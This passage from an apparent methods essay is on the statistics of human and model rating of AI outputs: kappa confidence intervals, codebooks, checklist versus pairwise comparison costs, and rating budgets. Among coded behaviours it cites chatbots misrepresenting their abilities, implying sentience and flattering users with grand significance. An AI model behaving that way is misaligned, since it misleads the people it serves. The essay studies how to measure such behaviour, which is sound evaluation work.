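Suppose two coders label 50 outputs, each applies a code to half of them, and they agree on 45. Observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.50, and kappa is 0.80. The approximate standard error, a measure of how much kappa would vary from one random sample of outputs to another, is

standard error = √(p_o × (1 − p_o) ÷ N) ÷ (1 − p_e) = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.085

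A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.63 to 0.97, so the coders may be nearly interchangeable or may disagree too often for a code about safety.

*Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's K* recommends choosing a sample large enough to keep the standard error below a preset limit. In this example, an interval of ±0.10 around kappa would require about 140 outputs, and one of ±0.05 about 550. CRAN's *Sample Size Estimation Functions for Studies of Interobserver Agreement*, a free software package, makes similar calculations from the expected prevalence, the number of raters and the desired interval.

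These intervals account only for sampling error, which *Agreement Coefficients and Statistical Inference* attributes to the difference between the outputs in the check and all the outputs the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. They don't account for the choice of coders, and a different pair might get a different kappa on the same 50 outputs.

Rare codes need far larger samples. If a code applies to 6% of outputs, a random sample of 50 will contain about three cases on average, and nearly one sample in five will contain one or none. In the next table, each coder applies the code to three of the 50 outputs, and only the overlap between their choices varies.

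| Outputs that both coders mark (invented example) | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

Each shared output changes kappa by about 0.35. For the second row, the formula above gives an interval from 0.16 to 1.13. Kappa can't exceed 1, so the formula isn't valid for this sample, and the sample provides almost no information about how reliably the coders apply the code.

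A random sample would need more than 800 outputs to include 50 cases of this code. Searching for likely cases, by keyword or with a model, and adding them to the check takes less work. But this raises the code's prevalence in the sample, which changes kappa, and the search may miss the subtle cases on which coders would disagree most. The team needs to report how it chose the sample and, if possible, give separate results for the randomly selected outputs.

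Repeated testing also makes a code more likely to pass by luck. Suppose the team requires a kappa of 0.70 for a balanced code whose true kappa is 0.60. On 50 outputs, the code will pass about 19% of the time. If the team runs three tests, even on fresh outputs each time, and the revisions in between make no real difference, the chance of at least one pass is about 47%. The team can prevent this by running a larger final test and committing to report it whatever the result.

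In *Can We Rely on IRR?*, Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017) used simulations to test the common practice of judging a whole corpus by a small double-coded sample. They argue that kappa is misleading too often in samples of fewer than 400 outputs, or even 2,000, depending on how common the code is. They accept a failure rate of only 5%, which is strict compared with the 20% chance of missing a real effect that researchers usually accept when planning the size of a study. Few teams could afford to double-code 2,000 long texts, but their argument is a good reason to publish a confidence interval beside every kappa.

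### A taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents a codebook of 14 types of failure in systems where several AI agents work together, such as repeating a finished step or stopping before the task is complete. Coders apply it to traces, which are full records of one attempt at a task. Three coders labelled five traces with the first draft of the codebook, revised the definitions together, and then tested the revised definitions on new traces.

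| Stage | Traces | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5 | 0.24 |
| After revision | 5 new traces | 0.92 |
| Same codebook again | 5 new traces | 0.84 |

Agreement was 0.79 on systems that had not been used to develop the codebook. The procedure is sound in its main features because the coders tested the revised codebook on new traces, ran a second test without changing it, and published the poor first result as well as the good later ones.

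The samples are very small, though. With five traces per round, the fall from 0.92 to 0.84 could easily be chance. The rise from 0.24 is probably too large for that, but the coders' discussions may have contributed as much to it as the written definitions, because the same three people took part throughout. Some failures occur in fewer than 1% of cases. A failure found in 1% of traces has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 15, so these figures can't show that coders would recognise it. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases the taxonomy on a close analysis of 150 traces and presents a dataset of more than 1,000 labelled ones. The high kappas are better evidence for that dataset's labels of common failures than for its labels of rare ones.

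Later schemes for similar systems give mixed results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a Jaccard index of 0.82 between coders for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. The index is the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose, with no correction for chance. Broad categories tend to score higher because two coders can choose different details within the same category. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on whether agents had "grounded" their work, a code that covers problems such as assuming facts without confirming them. Agreement may be low because coders have to infer from a conversation what each agent was taking for granted.

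### A codebook for harmful chatbot conversations

Moore and colleagues began with 53 codes and reduced them to 28 over three rounds of coding and revision. A language model then applied the codes to 391,562 messages. To check the results, the researchers drew 20 messages per code, 560 in total. For each code, the model had flagged 10 of the messages, and the other 10 were chosen at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer. All the coders were members of the research team and knew the codebook well.

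Fleiss' kappa was 0.613 for all 560 messages together, but ranged from −0.11 to 0.93 for single codes. Eight of the 28 codes scored below 0.40 and only nine above 0.60. The table compares kappa for five of the codes with how often the model found each behaviour, averaged over the 19 people.

| Code | Share of messages, according to the model | Kappa between human coders |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 0.93 |
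| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 0.79 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 0.38 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Chatbot says that others admire the user | 3.6% | −0.11 |

The finding about grand significance therefore depends on a code that the researchers applied inconsistently. None of the 20 messages in its check received a "yes" from all three coders. The model had marked 13 of them, and a majority of coders agreed with it on only four of those, so the true share of such messages may be far below 37.5%. The finding about sentience has much better support. However, 20 messages per code is a small sample. For two coders and a balanced code, a kappa of 0.60 from 20 messages has a rough interval from 0.25 to 0.95, and a third coder narrows it only somewhat. The differences between the best and worst codes are probably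 real, but those between codes in the middle may not be.

The choice of messages also raised the overall kappa. Kappa was 0.555 for the random half and 0.444 for the flagged half, but 0.613 for both together. The coders said "yes" to about 10% of the random messages and 59% of the flagged ones. Kappa is higher for the combined set because it includes the coders' agreement on an easy distinction between messages chosen because they looked relevant and random messages, most of which were not relevant.

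For two especially serious codes, Moore and colleagues checked every message that the model had marked, rather than a sample. Two of them read the messages and confirmed 69 of the 81 marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 marked as expressing violent thoughts. This is a sensible way to treat a rare code because it removes false alarms, though it can't find messages that the model missed.

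Other researchers can reuse a published codebook, but its agreement figures may not carry over. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 16 of the earlier study's codes, including grand significance, to test newer chatbots. They cite that study's kappa of 0.566 between its coding model and the majority of human coders. But the earlier study used a different model to do the coding, and its texts came from older chatbots. Measuring agreement again on the new replies would have been more informative.

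### Experts, crowdworkers and a model on empathy

The studies above test one group of coders with one codebook. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared three experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and several language models, using four sets of questions about empathy. They used 200 conversations, 50 for each set, in which one side described a personal problem and the other replied. People wrote the replies, so the results apply to AI-generated text only indirectly.

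Across 21 questions, two experts typically had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.58. The median was 0.60 between a language model and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its table supports 0.33.)

| Question about the reply | Two experts (median) | Model and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
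| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Does it paraphrase to show understanding? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Does it communicate understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

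Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and less about whether the reply showed understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that coders have to guess at intentions because a transcript doesn't show them.

Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median of three experts' scores, which contains less random error than one expert's scores. The figure of 0.58 compares one expert with another, so the model's 0.60 doesn't mean that it was more reliable than an expert. A fairer test would compare each expert, and then the model, with the other two experts. Even so, the model was much closer to the experts than the crowd was. The model did worst, at 0.17, on dismissed emotions, which may be the most important of these questions for someone in distress.

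Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and often read the same words differently. For example, the experts saw a reply that began "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. Only one of four crowdworkers called it dismissive, while the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged elaboration or showed understanding. The crowdworkers for one of the sets had an hour of training, but they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another on a question as simple as whether the reply explored the person's feelings.

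It is harder to say which of the four sets of questions is best, because each was used on different conversations. A difference in agreement could come from the questions or from the conversations.

### What high agreement leaves open

High agreement shows that coders can apply the codes consistently, but not that the codes describe the most important features of the texts. One of the four sets of questions in the empathy study has nine questions, including whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted and seen. Experts agreed fairly well on most of them. But for eight of the nine, the answers to the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation in an expert's scores. The experts were largely recording the same judgement repeatedly, so a few questions would have measured nearly as much.

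On six of the questions in the same set, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and only 0.11 with the experts'. So although the experts agreed with one another, their agreement can't settle whose view of empathy the codes should measure. The closer match with the crowd doesn't prove that the crowd was right. Kumar and colleagues point out that politeness may have inflated the scores of both the crowd and the support seekers, which would make them look alike.

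As with a checklist, agreement can't show what is missing from a codebook, such as a code for chatbots that avoid a question by asking for needless detail. A team can look for gaps by adding an "other" code with a comment box, and by asking someone who didn't help write the codebook to read some of the outputs that received no code.

A high kappa may not even show that people outside the team could apply the codes, because coders who wrote the definitions together share unwritten knowledge about what they meant. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* separates agreement within the team that made the codebook from agreement that another team could reproduce, and warns that using statistics only for the first kind risks "creating the illusion of rigor". By that standard, the kappas from the original coders of the multi-agent failures and the harmful conversations are evidence only of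 agreement within those teams. The better test is to give the written codebook to new coders and see whether they agree with one another and with the original team.

### The objection from interpretive research

Some qualitative researchers object to using agreement to validate a coding scheme. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke divide thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in texts, into three types. In "coding reliability" research, several people apply a fixed codebook independently and measure their agreement. "Codebook" research also uses a structured list of codes, often because a team has to divide the work, but doesn't usually treat agreement as the measure of quality. In "reflexive" research, the analyst develops themes through repeated reading, without a fixed codebook, and a second coder is not required or even desirable.

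Braun and Clarke's objection concerns the third type, reflexive research. In their view, meaning depends on context, and analysts use their background and judgement to find it. A researcher who has employed domestic workers may notice something in interviews with them that another reader would miss. If a second person codes the interviews differently, that doesn't make the first analysis wrong. Asking for proof of agreement treats the analyst's point of view as a source of error, even though it produced the insight. Braun and Clarke call such proof "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless" in reflexive work. They object to reviewers and editors who demand agreement statistics everywhere, not to the use of those statistics in the first type of research.

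O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge the controversy but argue that measuring agreement can benefit qualitative studies. It can make coding more systematic and easier to explain to others, and prompt a team to reflect on its assumptions. On this view, a disagreement is a reason for coders to discuss what each of them saw, and the discussion may be more useful than the coefficient. This answers the charge that the exercise is pointless well, but it doesn't quite meet the deeper objection, because a team can learn a lot from comparing codes without accepting that low agreement counts against an analysis.

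The disagreement is easier to resolve if we ask what the researcher does with the codes. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) ask what reliability could mean for someone building a theory from observations or writing about their own life. In such work, no one needs to apply the codes again. But a percentage implies that someone else following the same definitions would count roughly the same messages. If coders can't agree on which messages a code applies to, the percentage depends on who did the coding.

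Many studies of AI-generated text do both kinds of work. Moore and colleagues read conversations closely to find their themes and wrote a short account of what happened to each of the 19 people. Those accounts can be illuminating even if another reader would have stressed something else. But Moore and colleagues also claim that chatbots attached grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. That claim requires agreement between coders, and a kappa of 0.17 is too low to support it.

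## How the length of a checklist limits the number of outputs rated

A precise estimate of agreement, or of how often a chatbot meets a criterion, can take hundreds of outputs. The number a team can rate depends partly on the length of its checklist.

### A simple cost model

The first section counted scores as if each took equally long. A more realistic model separates reading, which a rater does once per output, from scoring, which grows with the checklist:

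time per output = reading time + C × time per criterion

N = total time ÷ (K × time per output)

In a hypothetical example, a rater needs 4 minutes to read an output and half a minute for each criterion, and the team has 60 hours of labour. With 10 criteria, an output takes 9 minutes, so the team can score 400 outputs with one rater each. With 30 criteria, an output takes 19 minutes and the number falls to 189. If two people rate each output, the team can score 200 outputs with 10 criteria and 94 with 30.

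Suppose half the outputs meet a certain criterion. The 95% margin on that pass rate is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ N)

which is 4.9 percentage points for 400 outputs and 7.1 for 189. The effect on comparisons is more serious. If the team divides its outputs equally between two chatbots, the margin on the difference between their pass rates is 9.8 points with the short checklist and 14.3 with the long one. A measured difference of 12 points would be larger than chance is likely to produce in the first case but not in the second.

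Tripling the number of criteria on the checklist reduced the number of outputs rated by less than two-thirds, because the time needed to read each output stayed the same. An extra criterion reduces the number of outputs rated by less when the outputs take longer to read.

| Reading time (invented example) | Outputs with 10 criteria | Outputs with 30 criteria | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a minute | 654 | 232 | 65% |
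| 4 minutes | 400 | 189 | 53% |
| 20 minutes | 144 | 102 | 29% |

A team that rates one-paragraph replies therefore has a strong reason to keep its checklist short. With 5,000-word reports, reading accounts for most of the expense, so it makes sense to ask raters more questions about each one.

In the model, every criterion takes the same time to check, but in practice the times vary. A rater can check in seconds whether a reply to the headache question gives a maximum dose, but may have to reread the whole reply to decide that it contains no unsafe advice. When rating a long report, a rater may have to search the text again for every criterion, which shrinks the advantage shown in the last row of the table. A team can replace the invented figures with its own by timing a few raters on a short and a long version of the checklist.

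### The cost of writing the criteria

The model also leaves out the time needed to write the checklist, which can take longer than the rating itself. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, wrote checklists for "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web and produce long reports. Their benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per prompt. One expert drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until the two agreed, and a third made the final changes. The project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion.

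Sharma and colleagues don't divide this total between writing and rating, but a rough estimate is possible. Nine experts rated 303 reports, three for each prompt, which averaged about 5,200 words. If a rater reads 250 words a minute and spends half a minute on each criterion, rating every report once would take about 170 hours, or 6% of the total. Even if rating were three times slower, writing and reviewing would still account for most of the hours.

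Suppose each criterion in the earlier example also takes half an hour to write and test, and this time comes out of the same 60 hours. The team can then rate 366 outputs with 10 criteria, or 142 with 30. The longer checklist now reduces the number of outputs by 61%, compared with 53% when writing time isn't counted.

A general checklist is written once, while a prompt-specific one must be written for every new prompt. Testing more systems on the same prompts reduces the writing time per report. If we count all 2,800 hours as writing, Sharma and colleagues spent about nine hours per report with three systems, but would have spent about 1.4 hours per report with 20.

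Checklists can also grow because each criterion gets longer. Sharma and colleagues had a language model rewrite every criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with added definitions and examples. They compared a model grader's verdicts with those of the human experts, using an F1 score on which 1 is a perfect match. The score fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, depending on which system had written the reports. Short examples written by people raised the score by 0.01 to 0.03.

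The large fall may exaggerate the harm. The experts seem to have judged by the original criteria, so if the rewritten versions required more, the model would have been right to answer differently. Still, a team should check that longer criteria improve the ratings before spending extra reading time on them, since this experiment provides no evidence that length alone helps.

### Hand grading at Epoch AI

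Some outputs are so complex that even a modest study takes a lot of work. The research group Epoch AI tests language models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its employees. This takes more work than most standard benchmarks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). The first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

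Epoch AI reports a later round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models in that round met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The index alone wouldn't have shown this, which is a good argument for hand grading.

The weakness is the small number of tasks. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an invented but plausible figure. With 11 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the average gap is about 17 points, so a measured gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Adding criteria to each task wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes from having so few tasks.

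### Comparing outputs instead of scoring them

Instead of a long checklist, a team can use pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two outputs and chooses the better one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing a value on its own. If that holds for AI-generated text, comparison could be faster and more accurate than a checklist.

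*JUDGMENTBENCH* (2026) tests this with 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase or finding weaknesses in a motion. The 51 raters were lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the outputs. For each task, the researchers asked it for work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgement. They generated 50 versions at each level so that the results wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad draft.

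Lawyers received one output from each level for each task they reached, and alternated between two rating methods. On one task they scored all three outputs with an expert-written checklist of 2 to 26 criteria, and on the next they chose a winner from each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 checklist scores and 1,530 preferences, and took about 242 hours. The researchers value the lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour, or $242,000 in total.

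The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality. For the checklists, they averaged the scores at each level. For the comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength and assumes that

chance that A beats B = e^(strength of A) ÷ (e^(strength of A) + e^(strength of B))

If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, A should win 73% of the time. The model finds the strengths that best fit the lawyers' choices. For each task, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the resulting order and the intended one. With three levels, the correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average 0.

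The mean correlation over the 30 tasks was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for checklists, a difference of 0.758 (95% interval 0.494 to 1.021).

| Share of tasks with the two levels in the intended order | Checklist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Excellent above good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |

Guessing would give 50%, and with 30 tasks the margin of error is about 18 points, so none of the checklist results differs clearly from chance. The checklists did no better on the widest gap in quality, between excellent and intermediate, than on the narrower ones.

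Comparison was also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per pair against 4.74 minutes per checklist score. If every judgement had taken the median time, the total would have been only about 171 of the 242 hours, so some judgements took far longer. The average time saved could therefore be larger or smaller than the difference between the medians.

### Why the checklists may have done so badly

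The result depends on the intended order matching the true order of quality, which nobody measured independently. The levels describe what the researchers asked Claude to write, and a strong model told to be "intermediate" may still produce good work. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare outputs from neighbouring levels. It preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67. The levels seem to differ on average, but they overlap a good deal.

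The three drafts may also differ in ways the checklist wasn't meant to measure. The instructions changed qualities such as nuance and depth, while the criteria mostly award points for specific content and deduct them for errors. If all three drafts covered the required points, a careful lawyer would correctly give them similar scores. The researchers reply that the lawyers' scores covered the full range, so the drafts weren't all close to the maximum. But scores could vary that widely because some tasks are harder than others, even if the three drafts for each task were nearly equal.

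Model graders produced similar results. When GPT-5.4 applied the checklists, the mean correlation with the intended order was −0.250, and it placed excellent above good on only 23% of tasks. The criteria therefore seem to have rewarded something other than what the instructions varied, and the lawyers' haste can't fully explain the failure. If the lawyers' preferences reflect what clients need, this is still a fair criticism of these checklists, but not of checklists in general.

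The researchers acknowledge two other features of the design that favour comparison. First, all six qualities rose or fell together, so a lawyer who noticed any one of them could pick the intended winner. In ordinary work, one draft may be thorough but unclear and another precise but shallow, and a checklist is better suited to recording such a mixture. Second, the instructions may have affected the drafts' style in ways that lawyers could recognise without judging the legal substance.

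The figure of 0.908 also comes from pooling about 17 lawyers' comparisons per task. When the researchers grouped the lawyers by years of experience, so that fewer judgements went into each ranking, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.74 for comparison and from −0.07 to 0.45 for checklists. Comparison had the higher correlation in every group, but a study with two or three raters per task is unlikely to get a correlation near 0.9.

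The study can't show whether lawyers agree more with one another when they compare outputs than when they score them. There were so many versions that different lawyers rarely saw the same output, and no two lawyers compared the same pair. In the 206 cases where different lawyers scored the same output, agreement on the checklist scores was 0.442.

Even a correct ranking leaves out much of what a checklist records. If two replies to the headache question both recommend 6 grams of paracetamol a day, a rater can sensibly prefer the clearer one, and the result won't show that both are dangerous. A developer who learns that a chatbot lost 60% of its comparisons doesn't know what to fix. The researchers suggest using comparison by default and checklists when a team needs to find out what is wrong with the outputs. That seems reasonable for choosing between drafts of similar legal documents. For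 medical advice, the checklist is the better default because each output has to meet a minimum standard.

### When comparison takes longer

Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, found the opposite on speed. At Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, they compared six ways of collecting human judgements: four kinds of scoring or choosing, plus written comments and interviews. The texts were eight short answers to a question about listening tests, two from each of four language models. Each participant used one of the four scoring methods, with five people per method.

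| Method | Average time (minutes) | Participants recommended for comparing the eight texts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each text from 1 to 5 | 26.4 | 13 | €69 |
| Answer yes or no for each text | 32.6 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Choose the best and worst of four | 38.2 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Compare every pair | 61.4 | 187 | €2,297 |

Pairwise comparison was the slowest and most expensive method because participants had to make more choices. Eight texts form 28 pairs, and participants judged every pair on ten qualities, such as correctness and fluency, which makes 280 choices. Participants who rated the texts directly gave 80 ratings, one for each text on each quality. Each comparison took about 13 seconds, which was faster than the 20 seconds for a direct rating.

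The lawyers had only three outputs per task, which form three pairs, and made one overall choice for each pair. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs, because N outputs form N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. At the lawyers' median speeds, rating six outputs would take about 28 minutes with a checklist and 29 minutes by comparing every pair. Rating 100 outputs would take about 8 hours with the checklist and 158 hours by comparing all 4,950 pairs.

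The Bradley–Terry model can estimate strengths without a comparison of every pair, as long as the comparisons made link all the outputs. At the lawyers' speeds, comparison saves time if each output is in fewer than about five comparisons. Each output was in two comparisons in *JUDGMENTBENCH* and seven in the Fraunhofer study, where participants made ten choices per comparison.

The limit of five is probably too high for most studies. A lawyer comparing three outputs in three pairs has already read both texts by the last comparison. If every pair contained two new outputs, the rater would have twice as much to read per comparison, and each would take longer than 1.92 minutes.

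The difference in total participant time between the Fraunhofer methods is much less certain than the difference in time per participant. Comparison took 2.3 times as long per participant as direct rating, but its estimated total is 33 times as high because the sample-size calculation calls for 187 participants instead of 13. Popp and colleagues based those sample sizes on how large the differences between the texts were when five people tested each method. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so if the true differences under direct rating are half as large, the method needs about 52 participants, not 13. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five people per method are too few for meaningful comparisons between the language models, and the same problem affects their recommended sample sizes.

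### Tired raters

The cost model so far is based on the assumption that raters give the thirtieth criterion as much care as the first. If they tire, they may start to skim, or give every criterion the same answer. They would then work faster, and their times would understate how long it takes to complete a long checklist carefully.

Such errors reduce the information in each rating. Suppose raters give the wrong answer 5% of the time with a short checklist and 10% of the time with a long one, whether or not the output meets the criterion. A true difference of 10 points between two chatbots will appear as 9 points with the short checklist and 8 with the long one. The team needs about 27% more outputs with the long checklist to detect the difference equally well. The 189 outputs in the first example would therefore give about as much information as 149 rated with the short checklist.

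When Popp and colleagues interviewed their participants, three of the five who had compared pairs called the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants admitted to skimming because the texts were so repetitive. The five who had rated texts directly all complained instead about having to scroll up and down a long page. These are self-reports from very small groups, and the study did not measure whether answers got worse. The complaints about tiredness also came from people who compared pairs, so they are only indirect evidence about long checklists.

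Participants in the same interviews struggled to separate readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability, even with written definitions. They described some of the criteria as circular and redundant. Rating a near-duplicate criterion takes as much time as rating a useful one but adds little information, so near-duplicates are the natural criteria to cut first when shortening a checklist.

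*JUDGMENTBENCH* divided the lawyers' work into a faster and a slower half. Checklist scores had a mean correlation with the intended order of 0.001 in the faster half and 0.233 in the slower half. For comparisons, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.703 and 0.720. Hurrying may therefore harm checklist scores more than comparisons. But nobody assigned the lawyers to work fast or slowly, and the two halves may contain different tasks, so speed may not be the cause.

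The study also gives the number of criteria and the median working time for each task, which have a correlation of about 0.69. For instance, a set of three judgements took 5.4 minutes for the task with two criteria and 16.2 minutes for one with 24. The correlation doesn't isolate the time added by extra criteria, because complicated tasks tend to have both longer documents and longer checklists. The times also seem to include the comparisons, in which lawyers didn't use the checklist.

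Neither study gave raters checklists of different lengths for the same outputs, which a proper test of fatigue would require. A team could run such a test cheaply during its pilot by randomly assigning raters to a list of 10 criteria or a list of 30 that includes the same 10, then comparing accuracy on the shared criteria. If the shared criteria always come first on the long list, raters will score them while still fresh, and the test may fail to detect fatigue. Mixing them in at random avoids this.

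In the main study, the team has to choose between two sensible ways to order the criteria. Randomizing the order for each output spreads any loss of attention evenly across the criteria. Always listing the safety criteria first means that any loss of attention mostly affects the criteria at the bottom rather than the most important ones.

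## Dividing a rating budget between outputs, raters and criteria

Once a team knows how long its checklist takes, it can work out how many ratings its budget allows. It can use them to cover more outputs, more raters per output or more criteria. The aim is usually to estimate an average score, and in that case rating more outputs improves the estimate most.

### The error in an average score

Scores vary because outputs differ in quality and because raters disagree about them. With N outputs and K raters for each, the team averages N differences between outputs and N × K differences between raters. If these are independent, the variance of an average is the variance of one value divided by the number of values, so

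variance of the mean = between-output variance ÷ N + disagreement variance ÷ (N × K)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In an invented example, a team can afford 600 ratings on a yes/no criterion that about three quarters of outputs meet. The between-output variance is 0.10 and the disagreement variance is 0.08.

| Raters per output (invented example) | Outputs | Variance from outputs | Variance from disagreement | Standard error |
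|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.00017 | 0.00013 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.00033 | 0.00013 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.00050 | 0.00013 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.00100 | 0.00013 | 0.034 |

Disagreement between raters contributes the same amount in every row because the team always collects 600 ratings. Extra raters make each output's score more accurate but leave fewer outputs to average over, and the two effects cancel. A smaller sample of outputs also represents the chatbot's behaviour less well, so one rater per output gives the lowest standard error however much the raters disagree.

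This assumes that a new output costs nothing except the time to rate it. If each output also takes time to prepare, for instance because someone has to write criteria for its prompt, the best number of raters is

K = √(preparation time ÷ rating time × disagreement variance ÷ between-output variance)

The deep-research benchmark in the previous section took about nine hours of preparation per report and perhaps 34 minutes to rate one. With the invented variances, the best K is between three and four for the benchmark's three systems, and would be between one and two for 20 systems.

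The formula also leaves out rater severity. Because severity affects all of a person's scores, collecting more of them doesn't average it away. If R different raters each score an equal share of the outputs, the variance of the mean has an extra term:

severity variance ÷ R

Suppose the severity variance is 0.005. That is less than 3% of the total variance, close to the share among the physicians in HealthBench.

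| Different raters (invented example) | Standard error, 600 outputs | Standard error, 6,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

Twenty people who rate 30 outputs each give a much better estimate than two people who rate 3,000 each, but the team has to train all 20. Differences in how harshly raters score largely cancel out of a comparison between two chatbots if every rater scores as many outputs from one as from the other.

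With one rater per output, the team can't measure agreement. They can calculate the total variance, 0.18, but not how much of it comes from disagreement between raters, so they can't tell a vague criterion from a clear one on which outputs really differ.

### The formal case for more outputs

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing between two classifiers, programs that answer a yes/no question about each text. The classifiers might be two model graders that decide whether a reply contains unsafe advice. Researchers pick the one whose answers match human labels more often, and many collect three or five labels per text and use the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, a single label for each of many more texts gives a better chance of picking the right classifier. They haven't proved this for small budgets, but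 a numerical search over nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception.

A rough calculation shows that a fixed number of labels detects a gap in accuracy better when each text gets one label than when each gets three. If each label is correct with probability q, single labels multiply the true gap by 2q − 1, so with q = 0.8 a gap of 5 points appears as 3 points. The majority of three labels is correct 89.6% of the time, so the gap appears as about 4 points, or 1.32 times as large. But using three labels per text leaves a third as many texts, which makes the random error √3 = 1.73 times as large. For any q, the visible gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which can't exceed 1.5, so it always grows less than the random error.

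Suppose two classifiers are right on 80% and 75% of texts, their errors are independent, and the budget is 1,500 labels. If each label is correct with probability q = 0.8, labeling 1,500 texts once each identifies the better classifier about 97% of the time, compared with about 93% for labeling 500 texts three times each and taking the majority.

The theorem assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier. Suppose the better classifier alone is right on 15% of texts and the worse one alone on 10%. Raters label 60% of the first group correctly, perhaps because those texts sound misleadingly confident, and 90% of the second. With one label per text, the worse classifier appears to win on 15% of texts and the better one on 10%. Labelling more texts once each would only make the wrong result look more certain. Majority votes would correct it, but in this example that would take more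 than 20 labels per text.

Dorner and Hardt say that several labels per text may also be worthwhile if texts are expensive to obtain, or if the aim is to estimate a classifier's exact error rate instead of choosing between two classifiers. They also advise collecting several labels for a small sample at the start, so that the team can find out why raters disagree and improve the instructions.

### Simulations that favour more raters

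*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers simulated human ratings and two models that predict them. For each text, the simulator sets the probability that a rater will choose each category, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". It draws the human ratings and model A's answers at random from those probabilities. For model B, it mixes noise into the probabilities, which makes that model worse. The researchers fitted the simulator to five sets of real ratings and looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the models apart, trying 100 to 50,000 ratings in total and 1 to 500 raters per text.

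The models were compared on four measures. Accuracy is the share of texts on which a model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the raters' and the model's shares of answers in each category. "Wins" is the number of texts on which one model comes closer than the other to the raters' shares. KL-divergence also measures the distance between two sets of shares. The table gives the smallest sufficient budget for two of the measures, with the best number of raters per text in brackets.

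| Ratings data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
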